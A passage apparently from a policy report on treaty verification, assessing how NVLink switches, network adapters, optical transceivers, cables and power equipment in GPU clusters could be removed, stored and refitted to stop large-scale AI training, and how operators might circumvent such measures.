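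Refitting an NVLink switch tray requires more checks than refitting an air-cooled switch. Each tray has a small computer that runs the software controlling the rack's NVLink network, so that software is removed and returned along with the tray. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* gives the order for updating out-of-date firmware: the tray's management controller first, then its programmable logic chips and start-up firmware, with a reboot after each component. The switch's operating system is updated separately. Four lights on the front then show the state of the connection to each of the four cable cartridges. According to Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray front view*, steady amber means the physical link works, green means the logical link is up, and fast-blinking amber means there is a link error.

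Operators could replace the removed switch trays with spares. Lenovo recommends that customers keep spare switch trays on site, at least 2 per cent of the number in use, so that repairs don't have to wait for a delivery. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that means at least 250 spares, enough to refit 27 racks, which hold 1,944 GPUs. Even if those GPUs were only as fast as H100s, they could reach the draft treaty's limit in about six days. Inspectors would need to collect the spares along with the installed trays and ask the manufacturer how many trays it had delivered.

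The bigger weakness is that the GPUs stay connected through the scale-out network, for which each has its own adapter. Removing the switch trays does cut all NVLink connections between GPUs, even among the four in a single compute tray, because each GPU's 18 NVLink connections all go to switch chips, one to each chip in the rack. To isolate the compute trays fully, an agreement would have to require removing both kinds of switch. In the reference block, that means 72 NVLink trays and 44 compute-network switches, or 116 units (127 with the other SN5600s). Removing the accelerators means removing 144 compute trays, so removing the switches instead saves little work, and its main advantage is that the GPUs stay in place.

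### Vera Rubin and the hot-swappable tray

Technicians have to power off a GB300 switch tray before pulling it. In its 2026 description of its next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA says the switch trays are hot-swappable, meaning they can come out while the rack is running. It also says that the rack keeps working with some trays missing and that the network reroutes traffic when a switch goes offline, which can happen without interrupting active work. StorageReview calls this zero-downtime maintenance in its report from the CES trade show. Both accounts rest on NVIDIA's own claims, and they do not establish how many trays a rack can lose before it stops.

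Removing a few switch trays from every rack would slow the racks but disable nothing, which is convenient for an operator but partly a drawback for an agreement. NVIDIA's bandwidth figures imply nine trays per rack, each carrying a ninth of the NVLink traffic. If a rack could run on one tray, each GPU would still have about 1.6 terabits per second in each direction over NVLink, as much as its adapters provide to the outside network. Inspectors would have to remove all nine trays to be confident that NVLink was shut down.

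Hot-swapping also changes how a violation might proceed. A party reinstalling GB300 trays has to restart each rack before using it. In a Vera Rubin cluster, the racks could already be running other work, and technicians could reinstall the trays in stages without stopping it.

The same generation brings a new kind of scale-out switch, NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Photonics models, which house the components that convert electrical signals to light in the same package as the switch chip. Fibres plug into the front of the box. These switches have no separate transceivers to remove, so storing the optics at that end of a link requires storing the switch. The SN6800 has 512 ports at 800 gigabits per second, as many as eight SN5600s, so there are fewer, larger boxes to remove. It is liquid-cooled, so unlike the older Ethernet switches it would need draining before storage.

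### Where the switch shares a board with the GPUs

In eight-GPU servers, the NVLink switch chips are on the same baseboard as the GPU modules, not in a separate switch tray. In a Dell repair procedure for a server with A100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA model, the technician undoes four screws to take the heatsink off each of six NVLink chips, but the chips stay on the baseboard. Another 16 screws hold the baseboard to the GPU tray, and the procedure warns against removing any GPUs from the baseboard.

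Newer servers follow the same pattern. Lenovo tells technicians to take off a cold plate covering the NVLink switch chips before they remove the whole GPU assembly from a server with B200 GPUs. Its instructions for the cold plate require two people and a lift that can support 181 kilograms. NVIDIA's list of parts that customers can replace in its DGX B200 server includes neither the switch chips nor the GPU tray. The chips are almost certainly soldered on, like most large chips of this kind, and removing them would be a factory repair with a real risk of ruining a board that serves eight GPUs.

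An agreement therefore cannot remove the scale-up switches from these servers without removing the GPUs too. But removing the scale-out switches would affect these servers much more than GB300 racks, because the largest group of GPUs that could still communicate would be eight instead of 72. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would break up into 12,500 separate groups.

### Google's optical circuit switches

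Google connects its TPUs differently. In its TPU v4 system, electrical cables join the 64 chips in a rack into a cube, with four chips along each edge. Optical fibres run from the outer faces of the cube to optical circuit switches, where tiny mirrors steer light from one fibre into another without converting it to an electrical signal. A full system has 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

A cube has six faces with 16 chips on each, so 96 optical links leave it. Links from matching positions on opposite faces go to the same switch, which gives 48 switches in all, or one for every 85 chips. No GPU network has nearly so few switches per chip. Removing the 48 switches would leave 64 separate racks of 64 chips each.

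Replacing these switches might be easy, though, because an optical circuit switch only sets which fibres are connected. An operator who didn't need to change the connections could join the fibres directly in a fixed pattern. A full system has 6,144 links leaving its cubes, so this would take 3,072 joints. Technicians could no longer work around a broken rack by turning a mirror, but the system could probably still train a model. To prevent this, an agreement would have to remove the fibres or the transceivers as well. The TPUs' host processors also connect to Google's ordinary data-centre network, which offers another path between cubes, so its switches would have to be removed too.

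### Network adapters

The network adapters in the compute trays are the other end of the scale-out network. Removing them would also cut a GPU off from other racks, but it is harder than removing the switches.

A GB300 compute tray has four ConnectX-8 adapters for training traffic, mounted in pairs on two mezzanine boards, which are small circuit boards that sit above a larger one. The reference block has 288 of these boards, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 50,000. To remove one, a technician would have to take the tray out of the rack, open it, and probably disturb its cooling loop, since Lenovo's guide describes cold plates on the ConnectX-8 adapters. Some of the tray's data drives also connect through the adapters. Since the tray has to come out of the rack anyway, it would be simpler to store the whole tray.

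Adapters in eight-GPU servers are easier to reach. In the DGX-2 they are separate cards in their own tray, each held by one screw. The DGX B200 service manual (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how a technician replaces a ConnectX-7 card by taking out the card above it, removing the ConnectX-7 card, and detaching a cable. The list of customer-replaceable parts identifies this card as part of the storage network and has no separate entry for the adapters that carry training traffic.

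The storage adapters are a problem in the GB300 too. Every compute tray has a BlueField-3, a second type of network adapter that handles stored data and management traffic at 400 gigabits per second. If the four ConnectX-8s were removed, the tray's four GPUs could share the BlueField-3, with about 100 gigabits per second each, an eighth of their previous bandwidth. An inspector would therefore also have to remove the BlueField-3 or the switches it connects to. Adapters seem a poor choice for separation because there are far more of them than switches and most are buried inside the trays.

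### Keeping switches in storage

An air-cooled switch should be simple to store. It needs port covers to keep out dust, an antistatic bag, and a dry room. An NVLink switch tray needs more preparation because it has coolant channels. Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* begins with releasing nitrogen from the tray, which suggests that trays should arrive filled with pressurized gas. For compute trays, Lenovo gives the pressure as 25 pounds per square inch and has technicians attach a tag with the reading, the date, the coolant, and their name.

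This tag could help inspectors identify trays that someone had taken out and run. Running a tray requires filling it with coolant, so its nitrogen charge would be gone unless the person refilled it. A drop in pressure would be weak evidence, since seals leak and gas pressure falls in the cold, but inspectors could use it to choose which trays to open. Lenovo's packing instructions also call for sealing the tray in a plastic bag with a tamper label, and inspectors could add their own seals.

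The packaging takes up a lot of room. Lenovo puts each compute tray in a cushioned carton and allows four to a pallet. Switch trays packed the same way would fill 18 pallets for the reference block and 3,125 for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A forty-foot shipping container holds about 20 pallets on its floor, so the larger cluster's switch trays would need more than 150 containers. Its compute trays would need about 300 containers if packed in these cartons, far more than the 22 estimated earlier from their size alone. A custodian could save most of that space by building padded racks, which would also make it easier to count the trays and read their serial numbers.

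The owner would also worry about storing switches in a foreign warehouse, because they handle all of a cluster's training traffic and a custodian with months of access could try to alter their firmware. NVLink switch trays have security hardware for checking firmware, and their management controller supports attestation, in which a device gives cryptographic evidence of what software it is running. These features would help against altered firmware but might miss an extra chip soldered to the board. An owner with serious doubts would want to inspect every returning tray before connecting it to the GPUs, or would insist on storing the trays at home under joint seals, which would make the delay much shorter.

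## Can the optical transceivers and cables be removed?

Optical transceivers are the easiest parts of a cluster to remove and store. A technician can slide one out by hand while the equipment is running, and all 2,304 in the reference block's compute network take up about as much space as two cabin suitcases. They are also the smallest parts whose removal disables the scale-out network, because without them no light enters the fibres between racks. However, several companies make compatible modules, and their small size also makes them easy to hide.

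Cables vary more in how easily they can be removed. Fibres unplug easily but are awkward to pull out of a building's overhead cable trays. The copper cartridges at the back of an NVL72 rack can be removed only after all 27 compute and switch trays are out.

### How a transceiver works and how it latches

The compute network in the reference block uses twin-port modules, each with two 400-gigabit transceivers in one metal case. NVIDIA's datasheet *MMA4Z00-NS 800Gb/s Twin-port OSFP, 2x400Gb/s Multimode 2xSR4, 50m* describes a module that closely matches the one in the block's parts tables. The switch or adapter sends data to the module over eight electrical lanes of 100 gigabits per second each. Each lane drives a laser, which sends the data down a separate fibre as flickering light. Eight detectors turn the light arriving from the far end back into electrical signals. Two fibre plugs fit side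 by side into the outer end of the module, each carrying four fibres out and four back.

The inner end of the transceiver module is a card edge with metal contacts, which slides into a connector inside a metal cage. The module and cage follow OSFP, a standard shape specified by a group of manufacturers. The *Specification for OSFP Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable Modules* (OSFP MSA, 2025) requires the latch to hold against a pull of at least 125 newtons, about the weight of 13 kilograms. Once the latch is released, the module must come out with no more than 30 newtons (45 in some cages). Snagging a fibre should therefore not pull the module out, but a technician can remove it without tools.

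Cisco (2025) gives the maximum dimensions and weight of an 800-gigabit OSFP module. That module is built for longer fibres than the block's modules, but its outer shape follows the same standard.

13 × 22.58 × 116 millimetres ≈ 34 cubic centimetres per module

2,304 × 34 cubic centimetres ≈ 78 litres

2,304 × 100 grams ≈ 230 kilograms

Even if packing tripled their volume, the block's modules would take up only a quarter of a cubic metre, while its NVLink switch trays would need 18 pallets. The 400,000 modules in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would weigh up to 40 tonnes. Two forty-foot containers could carry them, and they would reach the containers' weight limit before filling the space.

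### Which modules to take

Inspectors could disconnect every GPU from the compute network by removing only the 576 modules in the compute trays' adapters. Because one module serves both of an adapter's ports, this works even where the ports connect to separate network planes. The other 1,728 modules could stay in the switches, where they would carry no GPU traffic.

The modules in the adapters may also be the hardest to replace with modules from elsewhere in the block. NVIDIA lists 668 twin-port modules with the same description in the network that carries stored data and users' traffic, but all of them are in switch ports, and switches and compute trays probably need different versions. According to the datasheet, the module comes with a finned top for air-cooled switches and a flat top for liquid-cooled systems. OSFP MSA defines modules without their own heat sink as a separate form, 9.5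 millimetres tall, with the depth stop moved so that they cannot go fully into a cage meant for finned modules. Finned modules are too tall for the cages meant for flat ones. Since GB300 trays are liquid-cooled, their adapters probably take the flat version, and none of the 668 would fit.

If inspectors instead removed all 1,728 modules from the compute network's switches and left the adapters alone, the operator could partly restore the network with modules from its storage network. Reconnecting one GPU through two tiers of switches takes three switch modules, so moving 432 storage-network modules would reconnect one GPU in each of the 144 compute trays. The other GPUs in each rack could reach the reconnected ones over NVLink. Each rack would have a quarter of its original bandwidth to the other racks, and the operator would still have 236 modules for storage traffic.

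If inspectors take only the adapter modules, a party needs 144 hidden or newly bought flat modules to restore that quarter of the bandwidth. These would weigh less than 15 kilograms and fit in a rucksack. If inspectors take every module in the compute network, and the 668 lookalikes as well, the party needs 576, weighing up to 58 kilograms. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 25,000 modules in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Taking everything makes the replacements about four times as bulky, but even 100,000 modules occupy only three or four cubic metres before packing.

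A party could buy modules from several makers. Cisco advertises that the optical side of its module works with any module that meets the relevant IEEE standard, whatever that module's shape. Some equipment makers refuse technical support for other companies' modules, but that would not stop a government from using them. To find modules, the joint gate monitors that Scher and Thiergart describe would have to search bags and car boots as well as lorries, which is much more intrusive than looking for GPU racks.

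Labels would help inspectors keep track of the modules they hold. The label on each NVIDIA module gives the manufacturer, the year and week of production, the factory and a five-digit serial number. Inspectors could record these details at the start and check for substitutions later, but they could not tell from the labels whether the owner has a second set.

The block's BlueField-3 adapters also have 288 smaller transceivers. As with the storage network's switches, removing them cuts off AI services, but leaving them in place preserves a slower route between trays.

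Switches with built-in optics have no module to pull. Inspectors could still remove the transceivers at the adapters' end of each link.

### Taking a module out and storing it

Juniper Networks' *Remove an OSFP or QSFP-DD Transceiver* gives the procedure for the equipment of one large network manufacturer. The technician:

1. puts on a grounded wrist strap and labels the fibre cable;
2. unplugs the cable and immediately caps both its end and the transceiver;
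3. pulls the ejector tab straight back, which releases the locking pins;
4. slides the module out and puts it in an antistatic bag, without touching its contacts;
5. fits a dust cover over the empty port.

The switch stays on while the technician removes a transceiver. The cover for an empty OSFP port has air vents, presumably so that the port does not disrupt the switch's cooling. Refitting a transceiver reverses the removal steps. Juniper Networks' *Install an OSFP or QSFP-DD Transceiver* tells the technician to slide the module in until the pins lock, and to turn it over if it does not go in easily.

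Switches run normally with some ports empty. *Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google typically leaves some switch ports in its data-centre networks without transceivers at first, because the modules are expensive and a new group of servers needs little bandwidth. Google adds the transceivers as traffic grows.

The transceivers and cables are easy to store. NVIDIA allows storage at −40 to 85 °C and 5 to 95 per cent relative humidity, as long as no water condenses. There is no coolant to drain or gas charge to maintain. The main dangers are dust and static electricity, which can damage the electronics. Each module and each fibre needs a cap at both ends, for a total of 9,216 caps in the block's compute network. NVIDIA ships its transceivers with caps and tells customers to keep them, but replacements are cheap.

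Wear is not much of a limit either. The OSFP standard requires a module to survive at least 50 cycles of insertion and removal without functional damage, and the connector and cage to survive at least 100. Removing a module for storage and later reinserting it uses one cycle. Inspectors could refit and test each module once a year for decades, though weekly tests would use up its rated cycles within a year.

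As with switches, an owner might worry that a custodian had altered the firmware, since Cisco's module accepts updates in the field. But modules cost far less than switches or GPUs, so the owner could replace the whole set. This would reassure the owner but complicate the agreement, because a standing order for replacements looks the same as one meant for a breakout.

### What dust does to a link

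Unplugging a fibre exposes its polished end, and dirt on that end can weaken or scatter the light. In some fibres, the core that carries the light is only 9 micrometres across. NVIDIA's *Maintaining NDR Connectors and Cables* includes photographs of a connector that wasn't cleaned between insertions, and dirt had covered its core by the second one. NVIDIA therefore tells technicians to clean the plug and the transceiver's socket every time they connect a cable, even if it came loose by accident.

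The reference block is less sensitive to dirt than this example because its compute network uses multimode fibre. The core of this fibre is normally 50 micrometres wide and has about 30 times the area of a 9-micrometre core, so a speck that would block the narrower core would cover only a small part of the wider one. But each plug joins eight working fibres, so dirt on any of them can affect the port, and a hard particle can scratch the glass when someone pushes the plug in. The block's modules reach only 50 metres, so a cluster that spans a large building needs single-mode fibre, which has the narrower core, for its longer links.

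A dirty link may fail completely or keep working with errors. Cisco's module tolerates a loss of up to 3 decibels, or half the light, between the two ends. Even a clean link with several connectors uses some of that allowance, and dirt uses more. When too little light arrives, the receiver misreads bits. The equipment can correct some of these errors, but a badly contaminated link slows down or drops out. GPUs in a training job regularly wait for one another's results, so one slow link can delay many of them.

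To refit all the modules in the block, technicians would have to clean 4,608 plugs and as many sockets. They use dry cleaning tools made for these connectors, since NVIDIA forbids applying liquids to the transceiver, and can then check the fibre ends under an inspection microscope. It is hard to estimate how many links would still be faulty afterwards. NVIDIA's datasheet attributes 80 per cent of transceiver link problems to dirty connectors, but it gives no method or sample, and the figure doesn't show how many links have problems.

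Large operators have better data but publish little of it. *Physical Deployability Matters* (Mogul and Wilkes, 2023) reports that Google measures "first-pass yield", the fraction of newly deployed switches or links that work without further repair. The paper gives no figure, and it notes that published failure rates for data-centre networks are scarce, especially for components other than switches. If, for illustration, 1 per cent of links failed after refitting, the block would have 23 faulty links and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have 4,000.

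The cluster could start training before technicians had fixed all the faulty connections. NVIDIA says that in a network with two planes, a job keeps running when a transceiver or cable fails, just as it does when a switch fails. A party in a hurry could also leave out the racks with the most faults. Dirt would make the return to full speed slower and more irritating, but an agreement should not rely on that to prevent a restart.

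### Unplugging fibres and pulling them out

Unplugging the fibres achieves very little if nothing is removed, because the loose ends hang beside their ports. To store the fibres, workers would have to lift them out of the trays above the racks.

Operators avoid removing cables when they can. Mogul and Wilkes of Google write that removing cables from a running network is risky because a worker might take the wrong one or damage something nearby. Google therefore seldom removes old cables when it adds new ones, and leaves enough space in the trays for several generations. NVIDIA's *Cable Management Best Practices* recommends removing abandoned cables that restrict airflow, though the risk of removing them remains.

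If an agreement had already shut the cluster down, much of the risk would disappear because no cable would be in service. Mogul and Wilkes consider decommissioning an entire data centre much easier in concept than decommissioning part of one. Removal could still damage the cables. NVIDIA bases its handling rules on damaged cables that customers have returned, most of which it could not repair. Under these rules, workers should not pull, twist, kink or step on a cable, drag its connectors over any surface, or let more than two metres of it hang unsupported. To follow them when removing 2,304 fibres tied down every 30 to 60 centimetres, a crew would have to undo the ties and unloop each cable from its tray. The crew could remove the fibres intact if it worked patiently, but probably not if it hurried.

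All this work would achieve little, because fibres contain no scarce chips and many companies make them. NVIDIA also advises operators to install spare cables in advance, so some replacements may already be in the trays. Large operators buy fibres in pre-built bundles, and Mogul and Wilkes report that these cut costs by almost 40 per cent and avoided weeks of delay in earlier Google networks. An operator could order new bundles if an inspectorate took the originals.

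Patch panels would make removal easier in networks that have them. A patch panel is a frame of sockets where fibres from different parts of the building meet. In the Google design that Zhao and colleagues describe, long bundles of fibre run permanently from the switches to the front of the panels, and short fibres called jumpers, on the back, determine which bundles are connected. The panels stand close together, and inspectors could remove the jumpers between the server blocks and the spine switches without touching an overhead tray. But jumpers are even easier to replace than long fibres, so removing them would achieve little unless the transceivers were removed as well.

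In Google's TPU clusters, an operator could replace the optical circuit switches by joining fibres directly. Removing the transceivers would also prevent this workaround, because they produce the light that the fibres carry.

### Putting every fibre back in its place

Transceivers of the same type are interchangeable, so only the fibres have to follow the port map. Removing every compute-network transceiver from the reference block would leave 4,608 loose fibre ends, while removing only the ones in the adapters would leave 1,152, eight at each compute tray. The other ends of those fibres would stay plugged into the correct switch ports.

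The difference matters because mistakes are common enough for Google to build its procedure around them. Zhao and colleagues call moving fibres at the patch panels the most labour-intensive and error-prone step in expanding a network, with thousands of links to change in a typical expansion. Google redirects traffic away from the links, moves the fibres, and then runs what it calls a cable audit. Each switch uses a standard protocol to send its identity to the device at the other end of each link. Software collects these messages, builds a map of the actual wiring and compares it with the intended map. A second test sends known data over each new link and counts the wrong bits, which detects dirty or damaged connections that the map would not show. The system then issues repair tickets automatically, and Google repeats the audit after the repairs.

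Mogul and Wilkes describe a larger rewiring, in which Google removed a whole layer of switches from networks that were in use. Technicians had to move many fibres in each rack of optical circuit switches without breaking or misconnecting any, which took several hours of labour per rack. Google could do it because software controlled the order of the work, moved traffic out of the way and tested for wiring errors.

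Other operators can buy similar tools. The NVIDIA Cable Validation Tool can check the wiring of NVIDIA's GB300 systems, including both the NVLink connections inside the rack and the Ethernet or InfiniBand links outside it. It also supports Vera Rubin clusters in which "shuffle" cables or boxes rearrange fibres between plugs, which makes the wiring harder to trace by eye.

Good labels prevent most of these problems. NVIDIA recommends labelling each cable at both ends and at points along its length, and using coloured ties to show where each bundle leads. It also recommends testing each cable before connecting the next, so that the technician finds any mistake before moving on. An operator with hundreds of thousands of fibres would more likely have several crews work at once and check the connections in an audit afterwards.

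An agreement could have inspectors remove the labels or mix up the fibres, which would cause some delay, but the inspectors could not be sure how much. The port map is only data, so the operator can keep a copy anywhere. Once the equipment is on, an audit can identify each misplaced fibre and its proper port. The operator could probably also train at reduced speed on a partly miswired network, as long as it connected most of the GPUs. An honest owner would have to do all the work of restoring the wiring when the agreement ended.

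Replacement fibres have to be the right type, but a buyer who knew the part number could easily get them. The block's modules need cables whose fibres cross over inside, so that the lasers at one end connect to the detectors at the other. The plugs have angled faces, marked by green shells, and do not work with the flat-faced plugs used for some older equipment.

### Short copper cables and cables with built-in transceivers

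Some scale-out networks use copper for their shortest links. A direct-attach copper cable has a connector permanently fixed to each end and plugs into the port that would otherwise hold a transceiver. It costs less than an optical link, but NVIDIA puts its reach at two to five metres, depending on the speed. A technician removes the whole cable by pulling the tab at each end.

Faster copper cables are also thicker. Mogul and Wilkes cite figures from Amazon, whose 2.5-metre cables grew from 6.7 to 11 millimetres in diameter when their speed rose from 100 to 400 gigabits per second. The thicker cables were much stiffer and had 2.7 times the cross-section, which was a problem in a rack with 256 of them. Amazon switched to active electrical cables, which can be thinner because they have electronics in the connectors. Both kinds can be removed without damage, though in a crowded rack the technician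 may have to move other cables first.

An operator could also get around the removal of transceivers by moving some switches next to the compute racks and connecting GPUs to them with copper cables, which need no optical parts. Copper's short reach would make this difficult for a large cluster, but several neighbouring racks could be close enough. An agreement that puts transceivers in storage should therefore also ban or count copper cables that fit the same ports.

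An active optical cable is a fibre with a transceiver permanently attached at each end. NVIDIA notes that the optical surfaces are inaccessible, so dust cannot reach them and technicians can install the cable like an electrical one. But to put the transceivers into storage, inspectors would have to pull the whole cable out of its tray or cut it, and cutting would destroy it. A cluster built with these cables is therefore much less suited to separation than the reference block.

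The block also has 568 ordinary copper network cables for managing the machines. Each carries one gigabit per second, compared with 800 for a GPU's adapter, so they would be of little use for training a large model. Inspectors might prefer to leave them in place, because they carry information on which machines are switched on.

### The cable cartridges in an NVL72 rack

The cartridges that carry NVLink traffic are much harder to reach, because they sit behind all the trays. Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* requires a trained technician to first take out every compute tray and NVLink switch tray. The technician then disconnects the power whip, which may take two people because the plug is tight. After that, the technician loosens 54 screws in a set order, removes the support bracket they hold and pulls out the cartridge. Lenovo's lifting warnings for the job cover loads of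 up to 55 kilograms.

The cartridge comes out intact, but removing the cartridges from all eight racks of the reference block would require taking out 144 compute trays and 72 switch trays. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, it would require taking about 37,500 trays out of almost 1,400 racks.

If the compute trays then went back into their racks, the GPUs would have power and cooling but no NVLink. Removing the nine switch trays from each rack would do the same with much less work. Removing the cartridges is harder to reverse, because refitting them requires emptying the rack again, and a hidden stock of switch trays would be useless until then. But every compute tray would go through two extra rounds of removal and insertion, each of which could bend the connectors on a tray that holds four GPUs. The GPUs could also still communicate through their network adapters unless the transceivers or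 scale-out switches were in storage too. An owner willing to have every compute tray removed could instead store the trays and leave the cartridges in place.

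## Can the power distribution be removed?

Technicians can remove most of a cluster's power equipment intact, from the transformers outside the building to the power supplies in the racks. Only the last stage, the voltage regulators on the accelerators' own boards, has to stay. The power supplies are the easiest stage to remove. They come out by hand, and the 384 in the reference block fill less than a cubic metre. Without them, everything in the racks stops, including any AI services. The weakness of removing them is that several companies make compatible supplies, and a resourceful party could build a substitute from ordinary equipment.

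### From the grid to the chip

A large data centre takes power from the grid at high voltage, and a substation transformer lowers the voltage for distribution around the site. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, reports that many of the largest AI sites distribute power at 34,500 volts. Smaller transformers then lower it to 415 or 480 volts. The current passes through switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries supply power during an outage until backup generators start. Floor-standing distribution units split the current among busways, long conductors above the rows of racks. Tap-off boxes on the busways feed the power whips, each of which runs to one power shelf.

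The shelves send direct current to the trays through the busbar at 50 volts. Converters inside each tray lower this to the roughly 1 volt that a GPU's circuits need. At that voltage, a GPU drawing 1,400 watts takes well over a thousand amps, and even a short cable would waste much of the power. The last regulators are therefore soldered to the same board as the GPU package, very close to it. Removing them would be a factory repair with a real risk of damaging the board, so they are not separable parts.

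Vertiv's *2x 1.15MW NVIDIA Blackwell DGX SuperPODs*, a reference design from a power and cooling equipment maker, gives equipment counts for the power distribution stages outside the racks. It covers two groups of eight GPU racks, at 127 kilowatts per rack. Lenovo puts a GB300 rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks up to 155, so one of Vertiv's groups is close to the reference block.

| Part | Number for the block | What else loses power | How it comes out |
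|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformer and switchgear | Shared with the site | Cooling and everything else on site | Cranes and heavy lorries |
| UPS | 2 (half of 4 shared by two groups) | Storage and network racks | Electricians disconnect the cabinet |
| Floor-standing distribution unit | 4 | Probably storage and network racks | Electricians disconnect the cabinet |
| Power whip | 64 | Nothing | Unplugs |
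| Power shelf | 64 | Nothing | Trained technician with a lift |
| Power supply | 384 | Nothing | By hand |
| Busbar | 8 | Nothing | After workers empty the rack |
| Voltage regulators | On every GPU board | Nothing | Not separable |

The counts inside the racks assume eight shelves per rack, each with six supplies. Lenovo also sells a version with six shelves, which would reduce the block's total to 48 shelves and 288 supplies.

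### Taking the supplies out of a rack

Lenovo's *Remove a hot-swap power supply unit from a power shelf* describes holding down a release tab, then pulling the supply out by its handle. The rest of the rack can keep running. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* limits the replacement of power shelves and busbars to trained technicians, but not that of power supplies.

Refitting a power supply is nearly as simple as removing it. According to NVIDIA's service manual for the DGX GB200 (2025), the technician pushes the supply in until it clicks, checks for a green light and confirms its health through the shelf's management module. A replacement may also need a firmware update.

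Hot-swapping is possible because the rack has far more supplies than it needs, which is awkward for an agreement:

135 kilowatts ÷ 5.5 kilowatts per supply ≈ 25 supplies needed

8 shelves × 6 supplies = 48 supplies installed

Inspectors could take 23 power supplies from every rack, 184 across the block, and the racks could still run at normal power. Emptying half the racks would not do much more, because the operator could move spare supplies over from the others. The operator could also switch off some trays or limit the power each GPU draws, so inspectors would need to take all 384 supplies to stop the racks from running.

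They could also take the shelves. In Lenovo's *Remove a power shelf from the rack*, the technician unplugs the whip and pulls out all six supplies and the management module. Only two screws then hold the shelf in place. As with trays, Lenovo requires a lift and warns against leaving several shelves open at once. *Install a power shelf to the rack* reverses the order and ends with pushing the whip in until it clicks.

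The power supplies have to come out before the shelf does, and the shelf cannot power anything without them. Removing the shelves too would deprive the owner of ready-made frames for substitute supplies, including the clips that grip the busbar, but it would mean handling 64 objects that are heavier and more awkward than the supplies.

Removing the busbar takes much more work. Lenovo's *Remove the busbar from* requires a trained technician to take out every compute tray, NVLink switch tray, management switch and power shelf first. In a rack with eight power shelves, that is 37 units. The technician then removes the cable cartridges' support bracket, loosens 12 screws on the busbar's bracket and five on the busbar, and slides the busbar out. It comes off intact, but a competent workshop could probably copy it because it is just a shaped piece of metal. As with the cable cartridges, storing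 the compute trays, which have to come out first anyway, would make more sense than storing the busbar.

Unplugging the whips is quick but achieves even less, because they are easy to replace. Lenovo sells them in lengths of 1.5 and 3.5 metres, each ending in a standard 60-amp industrial plug, and an electrician could make more.

### Hundreds of small units or a few large ones

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 67,000 power supplies. Six of them fit in a shelf with a volume of 14 litres. If packing triples that volume, the cluster's supplies would need about seven forty-foot containers, or perhaps a few more because of their weight. On the same assumption, the cluster's 25,000 compute trays, each just under 15 litres by Lenovo's dimensions, would need about 16 containers. The earlier estimate of 22 used a rounder figure for the trays.

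The large machines are much harder to move. A big substation transformer can weigh more than 100 tonnes, and its owner normally drains the oil before moving it. A jolt on the road can shift the windings inside, and the damage may not show until someone reconnects the transformer. Losing a large transformer would also be much more serious than losing a power supply, because buyers often wait years for delivery.

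Large outdoor equipment is easier for inspectors to monitor than power supplies. A transformer stands in the open, so satellite images can show that it has been removed. Power supplies are indoors, so inspectors would have to enter the building to check them. They could then check each shelf at a glance, because missing supplies leave obvious gaps at the front of the rack, and cameras could watch those gaps between visits.

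Transformers and switchgear also power equipment unrelated to training. Another Vertiv reference design uses the same four 6,000-amp switchboards for computing and the rest of the facility. Removing them would stop the cooling and probably the inspectors' cameras. The UPS units are more specific to computing, because both Vertiv designs have separate units for cooling or facility equipment, but the computing units also power the storage and network racks. The whips and tap-off boxes are the first parts on the path from the grid that power only the GPU racks.

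Removing the UPS might not stop training. Its purpose is to keep the racks running through a power cut, and large units normally have a bypass so that technicians can service them without cutting power to the racks. Electricians could also run cables around a missing UPS or distribution unit. The shelves accept three-phase power anywhere from 346 to 480 volts, so the new connection would not have to supply exactly the same voltage as the old one.

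Removing the substation transformer would cut the whole site off from the grid, but large data centres usually have backup generators, which connect downstream of it. The racks in a 100,000-GPU cluster need about 190 megawatts, which would take roughly a tanker of diesel every hour. A four-month training run on diesel would be impractical, but the fuel already in the tanks would probably last long enough to reach the draft treaty's training limit, because 100,000 H100s could reach it in 2.8 hours and GB300 GPUs are faster. The reference block needs only about 1.1 megawatts plus cooling, which a few hired generators on trailers could supply for weeks. An agreement that relied on removing the transformer would therefore have to cover generators too, including those on nearby sites.

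### Storage, capacitors and batteries

Power supplies for GB300 racks are air-cooled, so they have no coolant to drain. They need antistatic bags, padding and a dry room. Their one unusual feature is the amount of energy storage inside. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports that electrolytic capacitors fill about half the volume of each supply. These capacitors can deteriorate after years without voltage because their thin insulating oxide layer breaks down. Applying voltage gradually usually restores it, so a custodian storing supplies for several years might want to power them up occasionally on a test bench.

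Batteries are harder to look after. The lead-acid batteries in many UPS units slowly lose charge and suffer permanent damage if left flat, so someone has to recharge them every few months. Lithium-ion batteries hold their charge better but keep best when cool and partly charged. They can also catch fire, so transport rules treat them as dangerous goods, and a warehouse full of them would need fire protection and space between the stacks.

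There is little reason to accept this trouble, because a cluster can train without batteries as long as its main supply is steady. A power cut would stop the run, but the operator could resume from the last saved copy of the model. The batteries could stay in place on a maintenance charge while the power supplies went into storage. If the agreement required removing the whole UPS, it would be better to leave its batteries with the owner, who already has a suitable room for them.

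### Separate power racks and 800 volts

NVIDIA is moving part of the power equipment out of the compute rack because of the current that high-power racks draw. A 1-megawatt rack needs about 18,500 amps at 54 volts, but only 1,250 at 800 volts. In 2025, NVIDIA estimated that a 1-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar. The rack's power shelves could take up 64 rack units, more than the 48 in a GB300 rack.

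The first step is a power rack that stands beside the compute racks and converts alternating current to 800-volt direct current. Huntington and Tu expected it to enter production in the third quarter of 2026, for use with Vera Rubin systems. It supplies about 660 kilowatts, enough for two compute racks. A full power rack has about 36 power supplies of 18.3 kilowatts each, six to a shelf. Eight Vera Rubin racks, with 576 GPUs in total, would need four power racks containing 144 supplies, compared with 384 in the reference block.

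These racks would be easier to detach. Each connects to the compute racks through plug-in cables, so workers could disconnect it and wheel it away without touching a compute tray. The plugs also have a safety interlock that switches the cable off if anything breaks its connection, which prevents a technician from unplugging it while it is carrying current. The interlock is needed because direct current sustains an electric arc more readily than alternating current, which drops to zero many times a second and gives the arc a chance to go out.

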